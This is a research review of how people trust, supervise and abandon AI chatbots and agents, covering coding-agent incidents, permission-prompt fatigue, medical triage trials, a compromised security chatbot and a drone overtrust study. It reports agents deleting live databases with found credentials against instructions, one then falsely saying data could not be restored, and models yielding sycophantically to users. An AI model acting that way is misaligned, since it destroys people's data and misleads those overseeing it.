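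| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students saw a risk in the agent sending the email without showing it to them first, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review it. In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without mentioning it.

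Pochampally and colleagues argue that high stakes alone do not make people withdraw trust, since choosing the wrong file for a graded assignment could do more harm than sending an awkward email. But in the file task, the agent only recommended a file and the student could still check it, so the agent had not yet done anything risky. The email task was the only one in which the agent did something that another person would see and the student could not undo. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks differed in several ways, so they cannot say which difference mattered.

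The email also had the lowest rating for success, which may explain part of the drop in trust. It explains less of the demand for approval, which was about two points higher for the email than for most other tasks. The researchers inferred regret from written comments and did not ask participants to rate it. The professor was imaginary, and the email came from a test account. A student might have judged the agent's writing more harshly if it had sent a clumsy message to a real professor.

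"Without authorisation" is also generous to the students, because the task was to write *and send* an email. They had told the agent to send it but wanted to check it first. An agent that follows instructions exactly can therefore still disappoint people who realise what they have asked for only when they see the result.

### Programmers who get annoyed and carry on

Failures annoy people but don't always make them stop. For *Emotional Strain and Frustration in LLM Interactions in Software Engineering*, Martinez Montes and Khojah (2025) surveyed 62 software engineers in companies and universities about the language models they used at work, mostly ChatGPT. Frustration and related feelings, such as annoyance and anger, made up 54.6% of the emotions the engineers described after a wrong answer. Some engineers were disappointed, and some blamed themselves for writing a bad prompt.

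A single mistake was often only annoying. Engineers became frustrated when the model repeated a mistake after several corrections, misunderstood the request or recommended a function that did not exist. Some disliked long answers to short questions. Two were frustrated by a model that apologised every time they corrected it. This fits the suspicion that empty apologies provoke users, but the evidence comes from only two people.

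Yet 48 of the 62 said that failure did not affect their motivation to finish the task. Thirteen said it made them less motivated, and one said it made them more motivated. The most common response to an unexpected answer was to change the prompt and try again, which 41 did. Others switched to another model, searched the web or solved the problem themselves.

The 48 respondents probably stayed motivated partly because they had these alternatives. They knew their subject and did not depend on the chatbot, unlike a bank customer who cannot reach an employee. They were also mostly describing conversations, in which a bad answer wastes a few minutes. The survey does not show how they would feel if an agent had changed 40 files before they noticed the mistake. Staying motivated also does not mean that they finished the task.

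Anthropic's session data come closer to measuring outcomes. A language model read each session, judged whether the user had succeeded and rated how well the user seemed to understand the task. Verified success also required firm evidence, such as passing tests or saved work. A session was "in trouble" if it showed clear evidence of a problem, such as an error, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. A session in trouble counted as abandoned if it then failed without producing any code.

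| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate to expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success, sessions in trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned, sessions in trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most sessions in trouble still achieved something, including most of those by novices. Many useful results leave no test or saved work behind, so sessions without verified success did not necessarily fail. But novices gave up far more often, so the engineers' persistence may not extend to people who know less about the task. Knowledge of the subject mattered more than a career in programming. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%.

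The model judged both expertise and success from the same conversation, so the link between them is partly built into the measures, as in Potts and Sudhof's study of skilled users. Anthropic made the analysis fairer by comparing sessions with similar kinds of work and similar estimated value, but novices may still have had less workable ideas. Anthropic also could not see what happened after a session, so it could miss harm in sessions where every test passed, such as a deleted file that nobody notices until the following week.

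### A database deleted in nine seconds

The best-documented loss of this kind happened on 24 April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, described it in a post the next day, and Railway, the cloud company that stored the data, published its own account. Both had reputations to protect, but they agree on which command caused the loss.

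According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate area for testing changes before they reach customers. The agent ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a unit of storage at Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

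To do this, the agent needed a token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system deleted the live database and the backups stored beside it without asking for confirmation. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

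When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. It also quoted a rule against running destructive or irreversible commands unless the user requested them. Crane called this reply a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can write a convincing account of a mistake once the mistake has been pointed out. The rule referred to commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, so it did not strictly cover cloud storage, although its purpose was clear.

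The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. The newest backup Crane could use was three months old, so he spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. They had not delegated anything to an agent, and most had probably never heard of the one that erased their records.

Railway later recovered the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab explains that a person who deleted storage through the company's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but a program sending the same command did not. Railway extended the delay to programs and to the backups. Crane had complained that every token gave full access. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that the process for creating them did not make the choice obvious.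 When some people on social media blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access, Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age.

PocketOS had relied on written rules, as many users do. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, changing the agent's instructions was the most common long-term remedy among people who had experienced a failure, at 36% of the remedies they described. Restricting permissions was more popular among people who had only imagined a failure. Written rules depend on the model applying them correctly in situations their author did not foresee. A token that could only manage web addresses would have prevented the deletion whatever the model did.

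### When the agent's report is wrong too

An earlier case shows how an agent's account of its own mistake can add to the damage. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software companies, was testing a coding agent made by Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes and, according to SFist (2025), had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent still deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

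The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin tried anyway and got the data back. If Lemkin hadn't tried, a reversible mistake would have become a permanent loss. Lemkin had believed the agent at first, even though it had just ignored an explicit order, and later said, "I would have challenged that." The agent was the quickest source of information about what had happened, but after a failure of this kind it was also one of the least reliable.

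Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones, improved its tools for restoring data and announced a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Lemkin was fairly forgiving and told Fortune that such tools would "get there" but were not yet ready for many commercial uses.

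Both deletions were obvious within minutes, but noticing a mistake afterwards doesn't help if nobody can reverse it. The data survived in both cases only because someone else had kept a way to restore it. Losing the only copy would have been a failure state, like the explosion in the bomb game, except that the user would not have known that a single mistake was enough to cause it.

### Who reads the permission prompts?

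One safeguard is to make the agent ask before each risky step, as the students in the email experiment wanted, but users may not read the prompts carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

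Someone who approves 97% of commands may still be reviewing them carefully. If only one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly careful person would approve 99.9% of them. According to the website Hyrax, Anthropic ran a more informative test that included dangerous commands, and people stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous ones, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

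The decline is consistent with people getting tired of clicking, but Anthropic counted prompts and did not measure tiredness. People may also have relaxed because the earlier commands were harmless. Learning from experience this way is reasonable, but it is dangerous when a rare command can delete everything. Similarly, Jones and colleagues found that people who had seen a chatbot give four right answers often followed its advice when the fifth was wrong.

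Anthropic's automatic checker stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. In August 2026, the company made automatic checking the default for most individual and team subscribers. Anthropic has a commercial reason to favour this change, because it benefits when its agent runs longer without stopping, but the gap between the checker's 89% and people's 13.6% is very large. Adding a person to the automatic check would not help much, because if people caught 13.6% of the 116 commands that the checker missed, about 100 would still get through.

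Users do seem to read some of what an agent shows them. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. A plan appears once, before the work starts, and describes the work in ordinary language, whereas a prompt may show a line of code in the middle of a task. But users may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the 39% does not show that they would spot a dangerous step.

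Users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions, according to Blockchain News. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned when to step in, or they may have needed to interrupt more because they no longer caught mistakes at the approval stage. Either way, interrupting is a poor safeguard against a deletion that takes seconds, though it works well when an agent is going round in circles.

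Some people instead check everything. One Reddit user quoted by Mittal and colleagues wrote, "I babysit most of [the agent]'s actions", and found that this took several times longer than doing the work alone. It would be sensible for that person to take the work back, even if the agent would eventually have succeeded.

As a compromise, the agent could ask only before steps that are hard to undo or that other people will see. The students rarely wanted it to ask before searching a folder, and fewer prompts would leave them more attention for the email. Anthropic's test does not show whether people would read these rarer prompts more carefully. With a delay like Railway's, nobody has to catch a deletion as it happens, but someone still has to notice it within 48 hours.

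## Medical, security and life-or-death advice: what higher stakes change

A coding agent can delete a database before its owner knows anything is wrong, whereas a chatbot that gives medical advice leaves the user to decide whether to act on it. The user can still ignore a bad answer or phone a doctor, but first has to recognise that the answer is bad, and failing to do so can be fatal.

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 1,298 participants, selected to represent UK adults, read medical scenarios written by doctors and imagined being the patient. In one, a young man develops a severe headache on a night out, and in another, a new mother is constantly exhausted and out of breath. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do, with options ranging from treating themselves at home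 to calling an ambulance. A panel of doctors had already agreed on the right answers.

The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* and VentureBeat's *Just add humans* reported the results from a 2025 preprint. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever method they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine. The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios with no human in between.

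| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of the models | At most 34.5% | 44.2% |
| Control group | 47.0% | No figure given, but at least as good as people using a model |

The fall from about 95% to under 35% in identifying the condition attracted most of the attention, but the right-hand column, which covers choosing what to do, matters more to a patient. The young man with the headache has a bleed around the brain, and he might not survive if he goes to bed instead of seeking care, even if he knows what the condition is called. People using a model scored about 12 percentage points lower on choosing what to do than the models did alone, and the models averaged only 56.3%. Even a user who passed on every detail and followed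 the advice exactly would have made the wrong choice in more than four cases out of ten.

People with a chatbot were worse at naming the condition than the control group, who mostly searched the web. The chatbots also failed to help people choose care, which is a serious shortcoming in a medical adviser, but the trial does not show that they led people to choose worse care.

### Where the conversation lost the answer

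Users sometimes didn't get the benefit of what the model knew because they had told it too little. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, told Command R+ about severe stomach pains after a takeaway but left out where the pain was and how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), about half of the mistakes appeared to start with users leaving out information or choosing it poorly.

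Small differences in wording could also change the advice completely. Two people had the same scenario, the young man's headache. One told GPT-4o about a "terrible headache", a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light, and it suggested that the cause was a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room. The other wrote that the worst headache ever had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told them to go to an emergency room. The first person had left out an important clue, the sudden onset, but a stiff neck and sensitivity to light were already worrying, and GPT-4o could have asked how the headache began. Bean told The New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Star, that users should not necessarily bear the burden of writing the perfect question.

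The rest of the loss came after the model had named a relevant condition. GPT-4o named at least one in 65.7% of its conversations, but no group of users did so in more than 34.5% of their final answers. GPT-4o's rate was roughly 29 percentage points lower in conversation than when it was given the full scenario, and the rate in its users' final answers was at least 31 points lower still. This split is approximate because some users may have reached the right answer without the chatbot's help, but it shows that better questions from the model would have solved only part of the problem.

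The models offered users an average of 2.2 possible conditions to choose from. The Decoder reports that users took up about 1.33 of these and that only about a third of their choices were right. Bean and colleagues point out that the replies often mixed good and bad recommendations. People who needed the chatbot's advice would probably have struggled to tell which were good.

This pattern is harder to classify than the overreliance in earlier experiments because the participant with gallstones accepted a wrong answer, while others rejected or overlooked a right one. Telling the public to trust chatbots less would have helped that participant but harmed the others.

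### Newer models and real patients

The trial used models that were current in late 2024, without the instructions that a product such as ChatGPT adds, and its participants were not really ill. An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times that ChatGPT's current models were much better at health questions and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question.

How a model asks questions matters, as well as whether it asks them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) uses four cases, written by doctors, in which a patient first plays down a serious problem. In one, the patient begins with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and only later mentions diabetes, a skipped insulin injection and strange breathing, which together suggest a life-threatening complication. In July 2026 the researchers gave the cases to three models chosen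 to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave home care advice before the patient had answered any questions. All three models did this in the vomiting case, and none asked about long-term illness or regular medicines. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask the most urgent questions first, the number fell to 0. But only one of the three models then asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines in its first reply, so the instruction improved the order of the conversation more than its content. The models were better at reacting to obvious danger, and even without the instruction they objected to 8 of 9 risky plans, such as going to sleep despite the symptoms.

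Tests of newer chatbots' triage advice have produced conflicting results. ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, appeared in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 written cases under 16 sets of conditions and found that it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) disputes how much this shows about ordinary use, because the original test did not let the chatbot ask questions and made it choose from four lettered options. In the second paper's tests, a more natural format raised accuracy by 6.4 points, and the models recognised the diabetic emergency every time. The forced choice caused some of the failures, but the paper also rejects the conclusion that natural conversation solves the problem.

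Newer models still make dangerous mistakes in some tests. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three made major safety errors, particularly in acute and high-risk cases. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), models and resident physicians questioned the same simulated patient in 60 difficult cases. The physicians found the right diagnosis in 48% of cases, compared with 27% for the models, and needed 40% fewer turns. The model that asked the fewest questions stopped after five turns and was right 25% of the time.

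None of these tests repeats the Oxford trial, because none has members of the public making the final decision. Tests that use simulated patients instead can miss much of what goes wrong with people. When Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with language models playing patients, the share that named a relevant condition rose to 60.7%. A trial listed by Syfrah (NCT07250516) has a more suitable design. It randomly assigns laypeople to use either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine.

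Results with real users are more encouraging, though they cover different outcomes. Xi (2026), summarising research by Cotte and colleagues for the website 2 Minute Medicine, reports that an AI symptom-assessment platform reduced patients' uncertainty and led them to use care more appropriately. Such a platform can ask patients set questions, so they have less opportunity to leave out details such as where it hurts.

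A Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients in a clinic while physicians watched. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the physicians never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set in advance, but corrected or added to as many as six conversations. This is reassuring about a supervised chatbot at one hospital, but it is little evidence that a person can safely use one alone at home, where no physician is there to correct it.

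*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested chatbots in a smaller role, helping people prepare to see a doctor, who would still be there to catch a mistake. People who used one of two structured agents felt prepared more often than people who used a plain chatbot, and clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive. Participants answered the survey right after the chat, so the study did not establish whether their appointments went better.

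### A security adviser that gave bad advice

Medical scenarios test whether people can get good advice out of a chatbot. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would notice when the advice turned bad. They told 15 participants that the study was a trial of a new security chatbot, and asked them to set up a work laptop with it. The laptop was a virtual Windows computer, and the participants could not use the internet to check anything.

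Each participant did five tasks in one of five orders. The chatbot gave mostly sound advice for the first three tasks, but for the last two the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give harmful advice, as an attacker might do inside a company. After each task, participants rated how trustworthy the instructions were. The researchers sorted these ratings into trust and distrust, using comments and behaviour to classify the middle scores.

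| Task | Harmful advice | Trusted it | Distrusted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Use three or four characters | 2 | 3 |
| Firewall | Open two ports to incoming traffic | 3 | 3 |
| Antivirus | Run two programs at once | 4 | 2 |
| Encryption | Leave the drive unencrypted | 1 | 4 |
| Screen lock | Turn it off or set the longest delay | 1 | 5 |

Distrust was more common than trust (17 ratings to 11), but participants still completed 16 of the 30 tasks by following the bad advice. The paper also reports that eight people followed all of it and four followed some, which would mean at least 20 tasks, so the exact number is uncertain. Either way, more than half of the tasks ended with a less secure laptop.

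One participant changed the firewall as instructed and commented, "I have little confidence in their correctness." This person had no experience with firewalls, could not search for a second opinion and had a task to finish. Another used the chatbot to open the two ports, then said they would never trust a chatbot to help an ordinary person secure a computer. These participants were right to be suspicious, but being suspicious did not help them work out the correct setting.

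People found it easier to reject advice when they could picture the danger. The risk of an unlocked screen is obvious, but running two antivirus programs sounds safer than running one, even though they can interfere with each other. Participants also judged the chatbot by whether its directions worked. One raised their trust rating from two to three after it correctly located the screen-lock setting, although it was telling them to turn the lock off. Another lost all trust when correct directions failed because the participant had opened the wrong program. Errors that people could see at once, such as a wrong menu, therefore affected trust more than harmful ones they couldn't see, such as leaving a port open.

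Fifteen people are too few to estimate how often employees would follow a compromised chatbot. The instructions also told participants to act on the chatbot's advice, and no real company's data was at risk. Some may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. The study is better evidence that people can distrust a chatbot and still obey it than of how often this happens.

### A robot that disagreed at random

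The highest stakes in this research are simulated, though the researchers tried to make them feel real. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people control a simulated armed drone. According to UC Merced's *Study* (2024), the researchers first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. They urged participants to treat the simulation as real.

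In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants decided from memory whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian, and rated their confidence. A robot, which had introduced itself as fallible, then agreed or disagreed. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, and participants never learned whether their decisions were right.

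| Result | Experiment 1 (135 people) | Experiment 2 (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on whether to fire when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the robot spoke | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The fall in accuracy applies only to the half of rounds in which the robot disagreed. When it agreed, people almost always kept their answer. Across all rounds of the first experiment, accuracy would have fallen from 72% to about 63%, still a large loss from advice that contained no information.

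The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen, and a box with a camera was nearly as persuasive as a humanlike figure. Participants' initial uncertainty mattered more. In the first experiment, people who changed their answer had started with an average confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept it.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust and suggest that people might have inferred that a robot which disagreed half the time was faulty, but that would have been difficult. Suppose a participant and a robot are each right 72% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree in about 60% of rounds, either because both are right or because both are wrong. A robot that answers at random will agree in 50%. Over 12 rounds, that is about seven agreements compared with six. Without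 feedback on which answers were correct, participants could hardly have told a good robot from a useless one, just as the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments did not learn to discount an adviser that was always wrong.

Following the robot when unsure would have been sensible if the robot had been accurate. The participants' mistake was to assume it was accurate without evidence, when being wrong might mean killing a child.

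### Do people check more or depend more?

When the stakes are higher, people may check a chatbot's answers more, because an error would do them more harm. Or they may depend on the chatbot more, because serious problems often come when they have little time, no expertise and nobody else to ask.

A simple rule makes the first prediction precise. A check is worth making when:

chance of error × chance that the check finds it × harm avoided > cost of checking

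Greater potential harm makes more checks worthwhile if everything else stays the same, but in serious situations other conditions often change too, and checking can become harder. Someone unsure about a dose of medicine can phone a pharmacist at noon, but at three in the morning may have to drive a long way to a hospital. A person who knows nothing about firewalls can study the settings for an hour with almost no chance of finding the mistake. Both predictions can therefore be true of the same person, who may have a stronger reason to check but more difficulty doing so.

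There is some evidence that people become more careful when the stakes are higher. In the Claude usage logs, conversations about high-stakes tasks were longer, and fewer users mainly accepted the output unchanged. In the drone experiments, people were less willing to change their answer from civilian to enemy than the other way round, which suggests that the thought of killing someone made them hesitate. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, people often questioned whether a robot adviser understood morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. But people may trust their own judgment over a computer's on moral questions and not on a port number or an image they saw for less than a second.

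The case for dependence is strongest where people lack a realistic alternative, as with the firewall. Health advice may often be like this. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. No doctor is there to notice an error at that point, and a falsely reassuring answer may lead someone not to see one at all.

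Neither the security study nor the drone experiments compared high stakes with low ones, so their compliance rates are not evidence that danger makes people more obedient. Følstad and colleagues did vary how critical their banking tasks were and found no significant effect on trust, but their participants had nothing real to lose.

Telling people how reliable a chatbot is might help them decide when to check its answers. Kellij and Kerstholt tested this in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot* with 606 people, who watched a video of an emergency worker asking a chatbot about a dangerous situation. Some read beforehand that the chatbot was about 75% correct, and some also saw its less certain statements in a different colour. Neither significantly changed trust. The message may have told people little new, since those who didn't receive it guessed that the chatbot was about 69% reliable. Only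 about half of those who did receive it remembered doing so, which may also explain the result. A warning that a chatbot is much less accurate than people assume might work better, if they notice it.

### How a more accurate chatbot can carry more risk

Accuracy alone does not show how much damage a chatbot's errors will do. A rough measure needs two more factors:

risk = chance of error × chance it goes uncaught × harm

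Suppose one chatbot suggests recipes and another advises on medicines. On an invented scale of harm, a spoiled dinner counts as 1.

| | Recipe chatbot | Medicine chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 10% | 2% |
| Chance it goes uncaught | 50% | 95% |
| Harm of an uncaught error | 1 | 10 |
| Risk per answer | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The medicine chatbot makes a fifth as many errors as the recipe chatbot but carries almost four times the risk. In 1,000 answers, 50 of the recipe chatbot's errors get through, with a total harm of 50, while 19 of the medicine chatbot's get through, with a total harm of 190. The medicine chatbot's harm of 10 per error is too low, since a poisoning is far more than ten times as bad as a ruined meal.

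Most of the difference in risk comes from how much harm an uncaught error does. If users caught half of the medicine chatbot's errors, its risk would still be 0.10, twice the other chatbot's 0.05. The more accurate chatbot would be the safer one if people used it for recipes. Even if they caught only 5% of its errors, its risk would be 0.019. The risk rises when good performance on low-stakes tasks leads people to use it for high-stakes ones. If users of the medicine chatbot checked its answers no better than they do now, its maker would have to cut the error rate from 2% to about 0.5% to bring the risk down to 0.05.

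The second factor should be the chance that a user misses an error *when there is one*. Someone may catch nine mistakes out of ten overall but almost none of the mistakes a good chatbot still makes, because those come in cases that are hard for everyone. A company that tests its users with obvious planted errors will therefore underestimate the chance of a miss. Harm also depends on how soon someone notices the error and whether they can undo it, so an agent's deletion is worse when there is no backup.

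### Giving up on good advice, or on checking it

The formula leaves out the harm from rejecting advice that was right, and this is one place where frustration could enter. Suppose the medicine chatbot, right 98% of the time, annoys people enough that they abandon its correct advice in 10% of cases. If a fifth of those people then do something equally harmful, the added risk is:

98% × 10% × 20% × 10 = 0.196

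That is slightly more than the risk from all its uncaught errors. An irritating manner could therefore do as much damage as those errors, but a test of the chatbot's accuracy would not detect it.

Hua and colleagues describe how a patient might give up in this way. One ChatGPT reply to the message about vomiting opened with possible causes and advice on bland food, and the question about medical conditions came near the end. A person in pain may be too tired to read that far, even if they aren't angry with the chatbot.

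Arguing with a chatbot can also make it drop good advice. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) tested *medical sycophancy*, in which a model shifts towards a user's false belief at the expense of accuracy. It was 2.8 times more common in conversations with several turns than in those with one. In the ChatGPT Health test, recommendations in borderline cases also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when family or friends played down the symptoms. The odds of a change were 11.7 times as high, with a wide margin of error (3.7 to 36.6). Someone who is tired of being told to go to hospital may insist that it is only a migraine, and the chatbot may then agree and stop advising them to go.

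Frustration could also stop people from checking. In the security study, one participant asked the chatbot several times for a reason to trust its advice and never got a satisfactory answer. On the next task, they asked repeatedly how to make a password secure, and it kept suggesting single words such as "hope". They finally made a password from a person's name and a pet's name. Another participant received contradictory answers about encryption, became confused and left the task unfinished, so the laptop stayed unencrypted, as the bad advice had recommended. Lit and colleagues asked about trust and helpfulness but not frustration, so these cases show people running out of ways to check, but not whether they were frustrated.

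A medical chatbot cannot avoid these problems by sending everyone to the emergency department. It would rarely miss an emergency, but most people with a stomach ache would wait for hours to learn that they were fine. After two or three such visits, they would have good reason to ignore further warnings, as operators do with an alarm that keeps going off, and might then ignore a real emergency.
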